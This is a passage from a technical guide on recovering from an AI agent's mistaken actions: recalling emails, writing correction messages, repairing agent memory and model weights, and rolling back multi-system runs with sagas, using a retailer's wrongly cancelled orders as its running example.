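Recall works best within one organisation. In Exchange Online, Microsoft's email service for businesses, a recall deletes the original from recipients' mailboxes, by default even if they have read it. The system keeps trying for up to 24 hours, according to Microsoft's *Work with Cloud-based Message Recall*. A recall can't remove copies that a recipient has forwarded by hand, and investigators can still find the message if the mailbox is on legal hold. Office 365 IT Pros' *Exchange Online Rolls Out Improved Message Recall* (2023) points out that someone may have read or printed the message before it was recalled.

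Microsoft's message trace shows a recall request as "Failed" even when the recall succeeded, because the system discards the request either way. The actual result is in the details of the "Drop" event. Mailbox audit logs don't show recalls. If an agent sent the message from a shared mailbox, the people who use that mailbox can't open the recall report.

For years, senders could recall messages only within their own organisation, a limit Microsoft attributed in 2023 to "privacy and legal reasons". Microsoft has since relaxed the limit, but the receiving organisation's administrators must first switch the feature on and list the outside organisations that may recall messages, according to its *Introducing cross-tenant message recall in Exchange Online* (2026). Microsoft planned to finish introducing the feature by early September 2026.

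That might help a company that sends the wrong contract to a regular supplier, but it doesn't work for messages to Gmail or Proton addresses, according to Office 365 IT Pros' *Cross-Tenant Message Recall and Duplicate DDG Detection Enhance Exchange Online Messaging* (2026). Microsoft's *Recall an email message that you sent in Outlook* also rules out Hotmail and live.com, Microsoft's own consumer addresses. Most of the retailer's customers probably use addresses like these, so staff can't recall the 420 emails.

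Chat services give the sender more control, because both sides read the same copy. Slack's *Edit or delete messages* says members can delete their own messages unless the workspace's owners have restricted this. In a channel that two companies share, only the company that sent a message can edit or delete it, according to Slack. Salesforce, which owns Slack, says deleted messages don't appear in exported data by default, but another workspace setting keeps them retrievable. Under the default, deleting an agent's wrong message also deletes the evidence, so staff should copy it first.

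WhatsApp users can delete a message for everyone up to two days after sending it, according to the consumer organisation Which?, but the recipient sees the note "This message was deleted". A customer who had not read the message will probably ask what it said. According to older WhatsApp guidance reprinted by The News, WhatsApp does not notify the sender if the deletion fails.

Text messages are harder to withdraw. Huawei Cloud's *Can I Cancel the Sending of an SMS?* states that nobody can cancel a message once the service has processed a program's request to send it. Ozeki, which makes software for sending texts, describes a cancel command for messages that have reached the phone network's message centre but not the recipient. The command could stop a text to a phone that is switched off, but most texts arrive within seconds.

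### An email system with an undo function

Deleting a message can also confuse people who have read it. Exchange Online used to delete recalled messages without telling the recipients, and some who had read one were puzzled when it disappeared. Microsoft's *Exchange Online Message Recall Updates* (2024) introduced an optional notice, which administrators can send to all recipients or only to those who had read the message.

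Brown and Patterson (2003), at Berkeley, had made the same distinction between read and unread messages two decades earlier. *Undo for Operators* describes their email server, whose operator could undo mistakes such as a badly configured spam filter. During normal use, the system records user actions such as "delete this message". To undo a mistake, the system restores all its stored data from an earlier copy, and the operator fixes the problem, such as the filter's settings. The system then replays the later emails and user actions, much as Warp later did for web applications.

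When the system replays the mail with the corrected filter, an email that a user read yesterday might now count as spam and disappear. The system therefore records what each user saw and compares it with the result of the replay. A change needs no explanation if nobody had seen the old version. If a user had seen a message that is now missing or different, the system puts a note in the mailbox to apologise and explain what changed and why.

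Users may also have acted on what they read. If someone deleted an email because of its content and the replay changes that content, the system can't determine whether they would still want to delete it. It therefore generally cancels the deletion, tells the user and lets them decide. Of the other later actions, it typically overrides only those that would destroy or overwrite something.

Brown and Patterson also had to deal with messages that leave the server. If a faulty configuration rejects an incoming email, the sender normally receives a failure notice. Their system immediately tells the sender that it will keep trying, and typically waits four hours before sending the failure notice. An operator who fixes the fault in that time can still deliver the email. Once the failure notice has gone out, the system does not deliver the email during a replay, because the sender may have phoned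 instead or sent the message to somebody else.

Both ideas apply to the retailer. Its agent could have told customers that their orders were under review and that a decision would follow that evening, which would have given staff time to stop the wrong cancellations. Now that the agent has sent definite cancellations, the retailer shouldn't quietly reinstate the orders and send the goods, because some customers will have bought replacements.

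The design is a limited model for correcting an agent's mistakes. The server controls its users' mailboxes, but the retailer can't access its customers' mailboxes or reliably tell who has read the email. Brown and Patterson also believed, but did not show, that users would accept altered mailboxes if given an explanation. They pointed to virus and spam filters that already replaced suspicious messages with a short notice.

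### When a customer relies on a wrong message

A company may have to compensate a customer who acted on a wrong message, even if it corrects the message later. *Moffatt v. Air Canada* (2024), a small-claims decision by British Columbia's Civil Resolution Tribunal, shows how this can happen.

Jake Moffatt's grandmother died in November 2022. On the same day, Moffatt asked the chatbot on Air Canada's website about reduced fares for bereaved relatives. The chatbot replied that a customer who had already travelled could apply for the reduced fare "within 90 days of the date your ticket was issued". The reply also linked to the airline's actual policy, which did not allow applications after the trip. Moffatt booked a flight from Vancouver to Toronto for C$794.98, then a return flight for C$845.38, and applied for the reduction within a week.

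Air Canada refused. An employee admitted that the chatbot had used "misleading words", pointed to the link and said the airline had noted the problem so it could update the chatbot. The update would help later customers but not Moffatt, who had already paid.

The tribunal found Air Canada liable for negligent misrepresentation. This requires that a company owed the customer a duty of care and carelessly gave untrue or misleading information, and that the customer reasonably relied on it and lost money as a result. Air Canada argued that it was not liable for what a chatbot told people. The tribunal called this "a remarkable submission" and held the airline responsible for everything on its website, including both fixed pages and the chatbot. It also saw no reason why a customer should have to check one part of the website against another.

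The tribunal intended the damages to put Moffatt in the position of someone who had never received the wrong information. It awarded $650.88 for the difference in fares, $36.14 in interest and $125 in fees, a total of $812.02. (The itemised fares and taxes in the decision differ by $670.88, so the tribunal seems to have made two $10 errors in the airline's favour.) Air Canada wanted to deduct a $200 coupon it had offered, but the tribunal refused because there was no evidence that Moffatt had accepted the coupon.

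This is one ruling about a small sum, and it does not bind other courts. The tribunal decided the case on written evidence, and Air Canada supplied neither the contract terms it relied on nor its own figure for the reduced fare, so a company with better evidence might do better. The case also concerned a chatbot that gave information, not an agent that carried out transactions, and the airline never explained what kind of software the chatbot was.

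Even so, the reasoning suggests that correct information on the order page may not be enough if the customer has a wrong email. The retailer should send the correction to the customer, and do so quickly, since a customer who has read it can hardly claim to have relied on the original after that. Someone who bought the $80 product elsewhere for $95 before the correction arrived might ask for the $15 difference. Whether the retailer owes it depends on local law and the terms of sale, but paying it would probably cost less than disputing it.

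### Personal data sent to the wrong person

The retailer's 420 emails contained wrong information but went to the right people. If an agent instead sends one customer's medical invoice to another customer, the information may be accurate, so there is nothing to correct. Staff should recall or delete the message if they can, ask the recipient to delete it and confirm in writing, and avoid repeating the data in their follow-up.

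If a message sent by mistake causes a personal data breach, the company may have to report it. Article 33 of the European Union's General Data Protection Regulation requires the company to notify the data-protection authority without undue delay and, where feasible, within 72 hours of becoming aware of the breach, unless the breach is unlikely to put people's rights and freedoms at risk. If the company discovers the breach at 2 p.m. on Friday, the 72 hours end at 2 p.m. on Monday. It can send the first facts by then and add the rest later, so it shouldn't wait for a complete investigation.

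If the risk to somebody is high, Article 34 also requires the company to tell them without undue delay. Staff can easily overlook the person whose invoice it was, because the agent never wrote to them. Lineage records can help, since they may show whose data the agent read before it wrote the message.

A safer design keeps personal data out of the message. The email could link to an invoice that opens only after the right customer has signed in. If the agent picks the wrong address, the recipient can't open the invoice.

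### Who should get a correction

The correction should go only to the 420 customers whose orders the agent wrongly cancelled. The other 180 customers' cancellations were correct, and an email about mistaken cancellations would make them wonder whether they could still get their goods.

Staff should check the list of 420 customers against other records before sending the correction. If the original email bounced, the customer may not know about a cancellation. An employee may also have phoned some of the customers with edited orders and agreed on something else. The people who answer the phones need the list and the text of the correction before it is sent.

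Sometimes a second message does more harm than silence. If the first had a harmless typo, a correction only takes up people's time. If staff recalled a message before anybody opened it, a correction reveals what they meant to hide. And if staff don't yet know which orders they can still deliver, an early correction may itself need correcting. But if customers could lose money in the meantime, it is better to send a short notice that the cancellation may be wrong and that details will follow the same day.

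A correction can also look like fraud. A criminal might well send an unexpected email that apologises for an error and asks the customer to click a link and pay $80. The retailer should therefore put the payment link on the order page and ask customers to sign in to the website as they usually do. The email should quote the order number and come from the same address as the original.

### What the correction should say

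A good correction states what was wrong, what is true now, and what the customer can do about it. It should cover the money as well as the order. The company has little reason to explain the agent's memory entry, and after *Moffatt* it shouldn't expect to avoid responsibility by blaming its software.

The email has to let the customer choose between keeping the order and leaving it cancelled, and explain what happens if they don't reply. The safest default for the retailer is to leave the order cancelled, because a customer who misses the second email will still think it is. The details depend on the goods and the refund.

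| Customers | Choice | If there is no reply |
|---|---|---|
| Goods available, refund settled | Pay $80 again and receive the goods, or keep the refund | The order stays cancelled |
| Goods available, refund stopped in time | Receive the goods for the original payment, or get the refund after all | The retailer refunds the $80 |
| Goods sold to somebody else (40 orders) | Wait for replacement stock, or leave the order cancelled | The order stays cancelled, and the customer gets or keeps the refund |

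For a customer in the first row, the email could read:

> **Subject: We cancelled your order 3172 by mistake**
>
> Dear Ms Ortiz,
>
> This morning we told you that we had cancelled your order 3172. The cancellation was our mistake, and we are sorry.
>
> We still have your goods and will keep them for you until 29 May. We have refunded your $80, which may take up to 10 business days to reach your account.
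>
> If you still want the goods, please sign in to our website as usual, open order 3172 and choose "Keep my order". You will need to pay the $80 again, but you can wait for the refund first. If you no longer want them, you don't need to do anything. We will not charge your card unless you ask us to.
>
> If our mistake has cost you money, please reply to this email and tell us.

The date should leave enough time for the refund to arrive. If staff stopped a customer's refund, the second and third paragraphs have to change, because the original payment still stands.

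The 40 customers whose goods have gone to other buyers need a different message. Telling them their order had been reinstated would be a second false statement and could lead them to turn down a replacement elsewhere.

> **Subject: We cancelled your order 3185 by mistake**
>
> Dear Mr Lindqvist,
>
> This morning we told you that we had cancelled your order 3185. We should not have cancelled it, and we are sorry. We have since sold the goods to another customer.
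>
> We are trying to get more, but we can't yet promise a date. If you would like to wait, please sign in to our website, open order 3185 and choose "Tell me when it's available". We will keep the price at $80, and you don't need to pay anything now. If you would rather not wait, you can keep the $80 refund and don't need to do anything.
>
> If our mistake has cost you money, please reply to this email and tell us.

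A program can fill in the names and order numbers, but an employee should read a few finished emails from each group before they go out. As with the new charges, each email needs its own key, such as `correction-3172`, so that the program doesn't send it twice if it restarts.

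## Undoing changes to agent memory and trained models

The customers now have a correction, but the retailer's agent still has the memory entry with the 5-day limit. Changing that entry is easy. It is harder to find everything the agent and its surrounding software have since derived from the entry.

### Where a wrong limit can be stored

An agent can get a fact from several places, and correcting one of them does not correct the others.

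| Place | What it holds | How to correct it |
|---|---|---|
| Context | The text the model receives for the current call | Start a new run |
| Memory store | Entries the agent has saved between runs | Edit or delete the entry |
| Summaries and search index | Text and numerical representations derived from the entries | Rebuild them from corrected entries |
| Model weights | The numbers that training has set, which shape every response | Return to an earlier version, or train the model again |

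A search index lets the agent find entries by meaning. Some indexes keep their own copy of the text, so if a program deletes an entry from the store but not from the index, a search may still return it. Most agents never change their model's weights while they work, so a wrong limit is usually only in the first three places.

### What deleting the entry leaves behind

The faulty entry, number 17, says "Cancel orders delayed by more than 5 days". Suppose the three summaries derived from it look like this:

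| Summary | Text | Sources on record |
|---|---|---|
| A | "An order is late enough to cancel after 5 days." | Entry 17 |
| B | "Cancel orders after 5 days and refund up to $100 without asking." | Entry 17 and entry 9, which contains the refund limit |
| C | "Customs checks cause most delays to imported lamps." | Entry 17, which the agent used to select late orders, and the order table |

If staff delete entry 17, summaries A and B still give the agent a limit of 5 days. Adding a new entry with the correct limit leaves the agent with two contradictory rules. *Always-On Agents* warns that an old summary can override newer information if the summary matches the search better, so the agent may follow the wrong rule.

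Memory software in current use does little to prevent this. Zhao, Dai and colleagues (2026), in *MEMOREPAIR*, tested six memory systems by deleting or correcting a source, or changing a tool that stored items relied on. Depending on the system and the type of change, 69.8% to 94.3% of the affected items stayed available to the agent. More than 90% of later actions in the test used information that was no longer valid.

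### Dependency-guided repair

Clearing the whole memory would remove the summaries, but also everything useful the agent has learned. *From Faulty Memories to Corrected Actions* (Wang, Yu and colleagues, 2026) proposes a more selective method. It starts with the record of a failed run, the memory store and a list of entries that somebody has identified as faulty.

1. **Build the graph.** A program links each user request, memory, claim, plan, tool call and answer to the items it came from.
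2. **Trace the fault.** Starting from each faulty entry, the program follows these links forward. An item that merely came later does not count as affected.
3. **Keep what has independent support.** An affected claim or plan stays valid if at least one of its direct sources is unaffected, not counting the user's request. A derived memory stays if its sources lead back to at least one trusted origin, such as a user's message, an unaffected tool result or an original memory that nobody has identified as faulty.
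4. **Plan the repair.** The program deletes the faulty entries. It quarantines an unsupported memory, which keeps it for auditors but hides it from the agent, if the memory still contains a detail found only in the faulty entries.
5. **Replay what the answer needs.** The program reruns only the affected steps that could influence the final answer, and always produces a new answer.

At the retailer, the trace from entry 17 would reach all three summaries, the 600 decisions and the agent's final report to staff. The program would delete entry 17 and quarantine summary A, which has no other source. It would rightly keep summary C, because the order table supports the summary's account of customs checks.

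It would also keep summary B, which still tells the agent to cancel orders after 5 days. Entry 9 supports only the refund limit, but the program does not check whether a source covers the whole text. Wang and colleagues acknowledge this weakness and give the example of a travel plan that sets a destination and a budget. The plan survives if it cites one sound source, even if that source supports only the destination.

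Summary A could survive too, if an unrelated entry says that standard delivery takes 5 days. A program that compares only the numbers would then find the 5 in a clean memory and no longer treat it as a sign of the fault.

The repair also would not give the agent a correct limit. When a step in the recorded run wrote the faulty memory, the program reruns that step to get a replacement. In one of the paper's cases, an agent changed a refund window from 30 days to 45 while updating a summary. The program deleted the new summary and reran the update from the earlier, correct one, which restored the 30-day window. Entry 17 was written before the retailer's recorded run, so the program has no step to rerun. Staff have to write the new entry from the retailer's policy.

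The method repairs only the agent's own records. Rerunning a step that calls a tool is safe only if the tool can be reset, recognises repeated requests, or has a compensating action. The retailer should disconnect its tools and regenerate only the final report.

### Immediate recovery and recurrence

Wang and colleagues tested the method on 150 simulated cases in shopping, travel and customer support. They planted four kinds of faulty memories: false values, outdated entries, entries about a different user, and summaries that misstate their sources. A case counted as recovered if the new answer contained every expected fact and none of the planted errors.

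With GPT-4o, the dependency-guided method recovered 85.3% of cases. The best alternative, in which a language model reads the failed run and writes its own repair plan, recovered 77.3%. The dependency-guided method also used 41.8% fewer model calls, averaging 5.7 per case compared with 9.8. Clearing the whole memory recovered only 40.7%, because it also removed information the agent needed for the answer.

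To test whether each recovery lasted, the researchers then loaded the repaired memory into a fresh agent and repeated the user's last request. The answer was wrong again in 26.6% of the recovered cases, compared with 12.1% for the language model's plans.

Recurrence is measured only on the cases that recovered, so the recovery and recurrence rates have to be read together. Multiplying the recovery rate by the share of recovered cases with no recurrence gives a rough estimate of the share of all cases that got a correct answer and kept it.

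| Model | Repair plan | Recovered | Recurred | Recovered and stayed correct (estimate) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | Dependency-guided | 85.3% | 26.6% | 63% |
| GPT-4o | Written by the model | 77.3% | 12.1% | 68% |
| Gemini-3.6-Flash | Dependency-guided | 73.3% | 9.1% | 67% |
| Gemini-3.6-Flash | Written by the model | 74.0% | 10.8% | 66% |
| Qwen3.6-27B | Dependency-guided | 66.0% | 6.1% | 62% |
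| Qwen3.6-27B | Written by the model | 61.3% | 19.6% | 49% |

On this estimate, the dependency-guided method was slightly worse with GPT-4o, about equal with Gemini and clearly better with Qwen. Each figure comes from a single run, so the small differences may be due to chance.

Much of the recurrence with GPT-4o comes from replaying so few steps. When the researchers replayed every step that could be rerun, recurrence fell to 7.1% and recovery stayed about the same, at 84.0%, but the number of model calls rose to 24 per case. The 18 extra calls are worth making for a memory that will guide thousands of later decisions, but may be a waste for a shopping assistant that answers one question and never uses the memory again.

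Outdated entries were the main problem. The method recovered 94.1% of these cases, but the error came back in 78.1% of them. One plausible reason is that deleting the old value does not add the new one to the store. The agent can answer correctly while the conversation is still in its context, but a fresh agent finds no value, and the test counts a missing fact as a recurrence. The retailer would have the same problem if it deleted the 5-day limit without saving the 15-day one.

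The benchmark is also a weak test of how well the method cleans up derived memories. The program examined 143 derived memories, found support for 141, and quarantined none. The results therefore mostly reflect deleting known faults and replaying the steps that produced them. Without the support check, recovery rose slightly to 88.0%, but the repair lost 1.4% of the good memories, whereas the full method lost none.

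Every method in the comparison also received the list of faulty memories in advance. In practice somebody has to find them, and entry 17 looks like an ordinary rule. *StateWise* (2026) deals with part of this problem by checking the stored records behind a proposed action against evidence from the current task, then replanning from the corrected records. At the retailer, this could help only if the agent could look up the real cancellation policy during the run.

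### Withdrawing every derived item first

Zhao and colleagues take a stricter approach, which would catch summary B. Their program, MemoRepair, first withdraws the faulty entry and everything derived from it, even items with other support. It then tries to rebuild the withdrawn items from valid sources, and returns an item to use only if that item and every rebuilt item it depends on pass a set of tests.

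The retailer's staff would supply a corrected entry with the 15-day limit. The program would withdraw all three summaries at once and write new ones. Summary B would become "Cancel orders after 15 days and refund up to $100 without asking." Summary C would be unavailable for a while, although nothing in it was wrong.

Rebuilding costs time and model calls, so the program can leave some items out. It gives each item a value and a cost, and calculates:

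net value = value − λ × cost

The number λ (lambda) sets how much the cost matters, and was 0.3 in the main tests. Suppose one summary has a value of 1 and a cost of 4. Its net value is 1 − 0.3 × 4 = −0.2, so it is not worth rebuilding on its own. A second summary, built from the first, has a value of 1 and a cost of 1, so its net value is 0.7. The program can't rebuild the second without the first, but their combined net value is 0.5, so it rebuilds both. A standard algorithm finds the best combination exactly, even with many dependencies.

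In one set of tests, where sources had been corrected, the program chose which candidates for repair to attempt and rebuilt 45.1% of all candidates. Attempting every candidate rebuilt 48.8%, and the selective approach cut the cost by 43%. More than half of the candidates stayed out of use either way. In another set of tests, where sources had been deleted, the program rebuilt only 5.1%, largely because most items could not be recreated without the deleted source.

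No affected item stayed in use in these tests, but the design guarantees that result as long as the links are complete. One missing link can hide a whole chain of later summaries. When the researchers removed 1% of the links at random, 17.7% of the affected items stayed in use, and when they removed 5%, 61.8% did.

The choice of tests for rebuilt items also matters. The false-pass rate was 88.6% when only an item's format was checked and 29.8% when only its task performance was checked. No bad item passed the full set of checks, but Zhao and colleagues caution that an item can pass and still be wrong in some future situation.

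### Restoring an earlier version of the whole memory

If staff know when the memory went wrong, they can restore the whole memory to an earlier version without tracing any links. ChronoMem (Su, Zuo and colleagues, 2026), built for Google's open-source agent software, saves a snapshot of the entire memory each time the agent writes to it. A user can restore a snapshot by giving its number or describing it, for example "go back to before the Paris trip".

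To find the snapshot a user describes, the program searches short summaries of what changed in each version. It combines a keyword search with a search by meaning, and another model ranks the best matches. The program then loads the chosen snapshot and deletes every later version.

As with a full database restore, the main drawback is losing later work. If entry 17 got its wrong limit three weeks ago, rolling back to the day before would also remove everything else the agent had learned since, such as one customer's request for Saturday-only deliveries. Staff could copy the current memory first and put the good entries back afterwards, but they would then have to sort good entries from bad ones, which a full restore was supposed to avoid.

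Choosing the wrong version is therefore a serious mistake, and the search often makes it. On one collection of long conversations, its first choice was correct for 20.5% of requests, compared with 12.0% for the best simpler search. On a second collection, the paper gives the figure as 33.4% in one place and 39.4% in another. A person should either confirm the version before the program deletes anything or choose the version by number.

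Restoring a snapshot works better than telling the agent to ignore what it has learned since. Researchers showed three models a full conversation, then asked them to answer questions as if the later part had never happened. They scored each answer from 0 to 100% by its overlap with the correct one.

| Method | Score on long conversations, three models |
|---|---|
| Instruct the model to ignore later information | 0.9% to 2.8% |
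| Search the memory without restoring it | 19.4% to 28.9% |
| Restore a snapshot with ChronoMem | 31.3% to 38.5% |

The scores are still low, partly because the program often restored the wrong snapshot, but they suggest that an instruction such as "forget the 5-day rule" is a poor substitute for removing the rule.

The search index needs a separate check. ChronoMem restores the memory in a single database transaction, but updates any outside index afterwards on a "best-effort" basis. If that update fails, the index may still contain text from after the snapshot.

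A rollback can also be limited to a single memory. According to Su and colleagues, Google's Vertex AI service keeps earlier revisions of each memory, and a developer can restore one by its identifier. If entry 17 once had the correct 15-day limit and somebody overwrote it, restoring the earlier revision would bring that limit back and leave unrelated memories unchanged, but summaries A and B would still be wrong.

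### When to clean the agent's history

Memory can also contain a history of what the agent did, such as "cancelled order 3172 at 10:14". Staff who learn that the cancellation was a mistake may want to remove the entry so that it does not mislead the agent, but removing it too early can make the agent's next run worse.

Pakhomov, Pang and colleagues (2026), in *Cleaning an Agent's History Hurts When the World Still Holds the Error*, tested this by freezing agents partway through a task. They edited the agent's history, left the outside world unchanged, and had another model continue. In their first experiment, the agent was filling in a grid, such as a weekly meal plan, and had already entered a wrong value. Two models each continued from 319 such points, with four versions of the history.

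| History the next model received | Next entries it got right |
|---|---|
| Original history | 50.1% |
| Original history and a note with no useful content | 50.6% |
| Original history and a note giving the mistake and the correct value | 65.8% |
| History rewritten as if the agent had entered the correct value | 43.7% |

The last two versions both contained the correct value, but only the truthful note helped, and the rewritten history was worse than no edit. The model may read the history as a list of finished work and not return to an entry that looks complete. That can't fully explain the result, because more of the loss fell on other entries than on the rewritten one.

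The note has to include the correct value. In a separate test, the correct value alone gave most of the benefit, while a note that only identified the error had no clear effect. Most of the improvement was in the entry the note mentioned, so the retailer would need a note for each affected order rather than one general warning.

The second experiment varied the state of the database as well as the history. After an agent changed a database, the researchers either kept the change or removed it. Independently, they made the history show that the change had succeeded or failed. The table shows how often the next model completed the whole task, averaged over two models and 65 tasks.

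| | Change missing from the database | Change present in the database |
|---|---|---|
| History reports success | 28.5% | 48.9% |
| History reports failure | 45.4% | 38.5% |

The models did better when the history was accurate, clearly so in six of the eight tested. When the history wrongly showed that a change had failed, some models made it again. In tasks that added a database row, Claude Sonnet 5 added the row a second time in 51% of runs, compared with 4% when the history was correct. If the row were a refund, the customer would be refunded twice and receive $160 in total.

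These experiments tested single edits, not the software that companies use to shorten or clean histories. Besides being true, the truthful note differed from the rewritten history in that it was a message from the user and stated that work remained. In the grid experiment, 71% of runs used all 24 permitted steps, so a higher limit might have changed the size of the effect.

The results still suggest that the retailer's staff should remove the 5-day rule immediately, because the agent could act on it again. Until they have repaired the orders, they should leave the wrong cancellations in the history and add a note to each, such as "Order 3172 was cancelled by mistake. The correct status is awaiting stock, which has not yet been restored." If the history instead showed that the agent had kept the order, an agent handling the customer's complaint might see nothing to fix.

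When staff restore the order, they should update the note at once. If it still lists order 3172 as cancelled, an agent might restore the order again or tell the customer that it is not coming. For orders whose goods have gone to other buyers, the note should record the actual outcome.

### Undoing changes to model weights

Suppose the retailer also trains its model each month on records of successful runs. Every tool call in the faulty run succeeded, so the 600 cancellations could become training examples. The model might then tend to cancel orders after 5 days even after the retailer corrects the agent's memory.

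How easily staff can undo training depends on the method they used. Many companies leave the model's original weights unchanged and train an adapter, a small set of extra weights that the software loads alongside them. Unloading the adapter restores the original model exactly.

Some teams merge the adapter *A* into the model to make it run faster, and save only the merged model. If they still have a copy of *A*, they can subtract it to recover the original model, apart from small rounding differences. But if they have trained the merged model further, that training built on the adapter's effects, so subtracting *A* would produce a new model rather than restore an earlier one.

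In that case staff can return to a checkpoint, a copy of the weights saved before the faulty training. This completely removes the influence of the bad examples, but also everything the model learned afterwards, as with a memory snapshot. If the company kept the later training data, it can repeat that training without the 420 wrong cancellations. *Safety in Self-Evolving Agents* (Chen, Feng and colleagues, 2026), a survey of agents that update themselves, recommends a register of adapters, records of the training data, and a rollback plan for each update. Without the register, staff may not know which adapter was active during the faulty run.

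#### Unlearning

Unlearning is meant to remove the influence of particular training examples without going back to an earlier version of the model. A developer usually trains the model a little more, so that it stops reproducing the unwanted examples but still performs well on others. This is closer to compensation than to restoration, because it produces a new set of weights and the old content may still have some influence.

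Zhao and colleagues compared unlearning to repairing the memory store, using a model with an adapter trained on tool use. They measured how many later actions used invalid information and how much the model still reproduced the examples it was supposed to forget.

| Repair | Actions that used invalid information | Suppression of the unwanted examples |
|---|---|---|
| None | 100% | 8.7% |
| Unlearning only | 83.4% | 85.7% |
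| Memory store only | 0% | 12.5% |
| Both | 0% | 86.4% |

An agent with faults in both its weights and its memory store needs both repairs. Unlearning alone left the faulty summaries and stored procedures in use. When only the store was repaired, the weights did not change, so suppression stayed close to its starting level.

Retraining the adapter on valid examples achieved 91.8% suppression, but took 8.4 times as much computation as the unlearning method in the table. The retrained model kept 96.2% of its other ability, slightly more than the unlearned model's 93.4%. For a small adapter, retraining may well be worth the extra computation.

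A suppression score of 86.4% does not show that the remaining influence is permanently gone, because a model can stop producing content that its weights still partly encode, and later training could bring it back. Zhao and colleagues measured suppression after the repair but did not train the models further to see whether the content returned. They say their method should not be taken as exact erasure. *Safety in Self-Evolving Agents*, which draws on 683 papers, finds little evidence on how well repairs last once an agent starts learning again. A company that needs certainty should return to a clean checkpoint, and one that relies on unlearning should repeat its tests after every update.

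### Copies in other places

A wrong fact can also spread beyond the memory and the model. Chen, Feng and colleagues follow information as it changes form, for example from a passing remark to a saved memory to a workflow rule. It can gain authority at each step. The retailer's 5-day limit went from a memory entry to a live configuration, where it affected programs that never read the agent's memory.

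The survey distinguishes three easily confused outcomes: blocking a harmful action, repairing the item that caused it, and repairing everything derived from that item. It cites SafeEvolve, a system that retires risky skills (reusable procedures that an agent has saved). In the tests, the agents never retrieved a retired skill again, but that does not show that other items made from it were repaired. A full recovery has to cover every place from which the fault could return, because an attacker needs only one route to succeed.

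For the retailer, those places include other agents that received the limit in a message, saved instructions that quote it, next month's training data, and backups of the memory store. Restoring last week's backup for an unrelated reason could bring entry 17 back. Staff can keep a list of withdrawn entries and check every restored backup against it.

They can also test the agent directly. With its tools disconnected, they could give it one order 8 days late and another 16 days late, and see whether it decides to keep the first and cancel the second. They should word the request in several ways, because different wording can bring up a different summary. The test is worth repeating whenever the agent condenses its memories or the company trains the model, since either could spread a copy that nobody had found.

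## Undoing a run that touched several systems

The retailer's staff now have a repair for each system, but the repairs depend on one another. If the warehouse ships order 3172 as soon as the order table lists it again, the customer gets the goods and keeps the $80 refund. Staff therefore need one plan that puts the repairs to all six systems in a sensible order. The usual starting point is the saga, a method from database research that several developers have adapted for agents.

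### Sagas

A transaction that takes hours can block shorter transactions that need the same parts of a database. Garcia-Molina and Salem (1987), in *SAGAS*, proposed writing such a transaction as a sequence of smaller ones, called a saga. Each small transaction commits on its own, and other transactions can run in between. The database system guarantees that either the whole saga completes or compensating transactions amend the part that was completed.

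Suppose an agent books a hotel (T₁), a flight (T₂) and a car (T₃), and each booking has a matching cancellation (C₁, C₂ and C₃). If no car is available, the saga runs like this:

T₁, T₂, T₃ (fails), C₂, C₁

Nobody booked the car, so there is no booking to cancel. Cancelling the hotel booking doesn't bring back any guest the hotel may have turned away while it held the room.

A saga starts its compensations when a step fails. At the retailer every step succeeded, so a saga would have finished normally with 420 wrong cancellations. Staff would have had to start the compensations themselves, and only for some of the orders. Having a compensation ready for each step would still have helped, because staff would have known from the start how to withdraw an event or stop a refund.

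### When reverse order is wrong

Sagas normally run their compensations in reverse order because later steps often rely on earlier ones. If an agent reserves goods and then books a courier, staff should cancel the courier before they release the goods. Otherwise someone else could buy goods that are about to leave for the original customer.

A deadline can justify departing from this order. Reversing the travel saga would cancel the flight before the hotel. But if the hotel allows free cancellation until 18:00 and it is 17:55, the hotel should come first. Neither booking depends on the other, so the change does no harm.

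Other repairs must wait for information or someone's decision. For each order, the retailer's agent changed the order table, published the event, refunded the card and emailed the customer. If staff undid these steps in strict reverse order, they would send the correction email first, before they knew whether the goods were still there or whether they could stop the refund. They would then charge the customer again without waiting for a reply. Meanwhile, the warehouse would keep reading the 120 waiting events.

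### Who supplies the compensations

Someone or something has to supply a compensation for each step. *SagaLLM*, by Chang and Geng (2025), leaves much of this to a language model. *Robust Agent Compensation (RAC)*, by Perera, Hapuarachchi and colleagues (2026), looks for pairs of tools that a developer has declared. Cloudflare has programmers write each compensation, according to *How we built saga rollbacks for Cloudflare Workflows*, by Kavitha, Malden and Venceslau.

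| System | Source of the compensation | Main risk |
|---|---|---|
| SagaLLM | A language model, as it turns a plan into a workflow | The model chooses the wrong action or the wrong inputs |
| RAC | A developer's declaration or, failing that, a language model | The software treats a tool with no known compensation as harmless |
| Cloudflare Workflows | The programmer, in the same place as the step | The programmer forgets a step or misjudges how it can fail |

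#### SagaLLM

In Chang and Geng's main example, a user wants to travel from San Francisco to Berlin and Cologne and back for at most $5,000. A model proposes itineraries, and the user chooses one. The software turns it into five bookings, each paired with a way to cancel it, and records which bookings depend on which. If the return flight booking fails, the software can cancel the Cologne hotel, the train, the Berlin hotel and the outbound flight, then replan the affected part of the trip. It also saves the details needed for cancellation, such as confirmation numbers and deadlines.

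The paper describes the result of a failed saga as a "coherently compensated return to the original state". But its example includes cancellation fees, so the traveller could end up with no trip and less money.

A plan written by a model can also leave something out. In one test, Claude 3.7 had to reschedule a Thanksgiving dinner after a flight delay. Its new plan left the oven unattended and moved dinner from 6:00 to 6:30, although the instructions ruled out both. To catch such errors, Chang and Geng have separate agents check each plan. A model could also forget one of five cancellations, though a dinner plan is only weak evidence that it would.

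#### Robust Agent Compensation

RAC works alongside an existing agent and steps in when a tool call fails:

1. Before each call, the software writes a "pending" record to a permanent log.
2. It runs the tool. If the call succeeds, it saves the result and marks the record "completed".
3. If the call fails and the error looks temporary, it waits and tries again.
4. If that doesn't work, a language model looks for another tool that could do the same job.
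5. If the alternative fails too, the software rolls back the completed calls, undoing each one before the calls it relied on. It finds the compensating tool for each call, takes the inputs from the log and runs it.
6. It adds a report to the agent's context, so the agent knows what has happened before it continues.

Developers can pair a tool with its compensating tool in the agent's settings or in the tool's MCP description. For example, a flight-booking tool can have an extra field, `x-compensation-tool`, set to `cancel_flight`. MCP's standard hints have no place for this information. The extra field doesn't specify the cost of the compensation, its deadline or who may carry it out.

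RAC treats a tool as having no side effects if it finds no compensation for it. Perera and colleagues explain that raising an error instead would interfere with harmless operations that have no compensation, such as printing text to a screen. But sending an email has no compensation either. RAC could cancel a customer's flight, skip the confirmation email the agent had already sent, and report a complete rollback, and the customer would still go to the airport. It would be safer to list such tools for a person to check, unless a developer has marked them as harmless.

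RAC also rolls back the whole run. At the retailer, that would include the 180 correct cancellations.

The researchers compared RAC with SagaLLM, an ordinary agent, and the same agent with instructions on how to recover. They used the model Gemini 2.5 Flash for most tests. SagaLLM's published code didn't run, so they tested a version they had repaired and modified.

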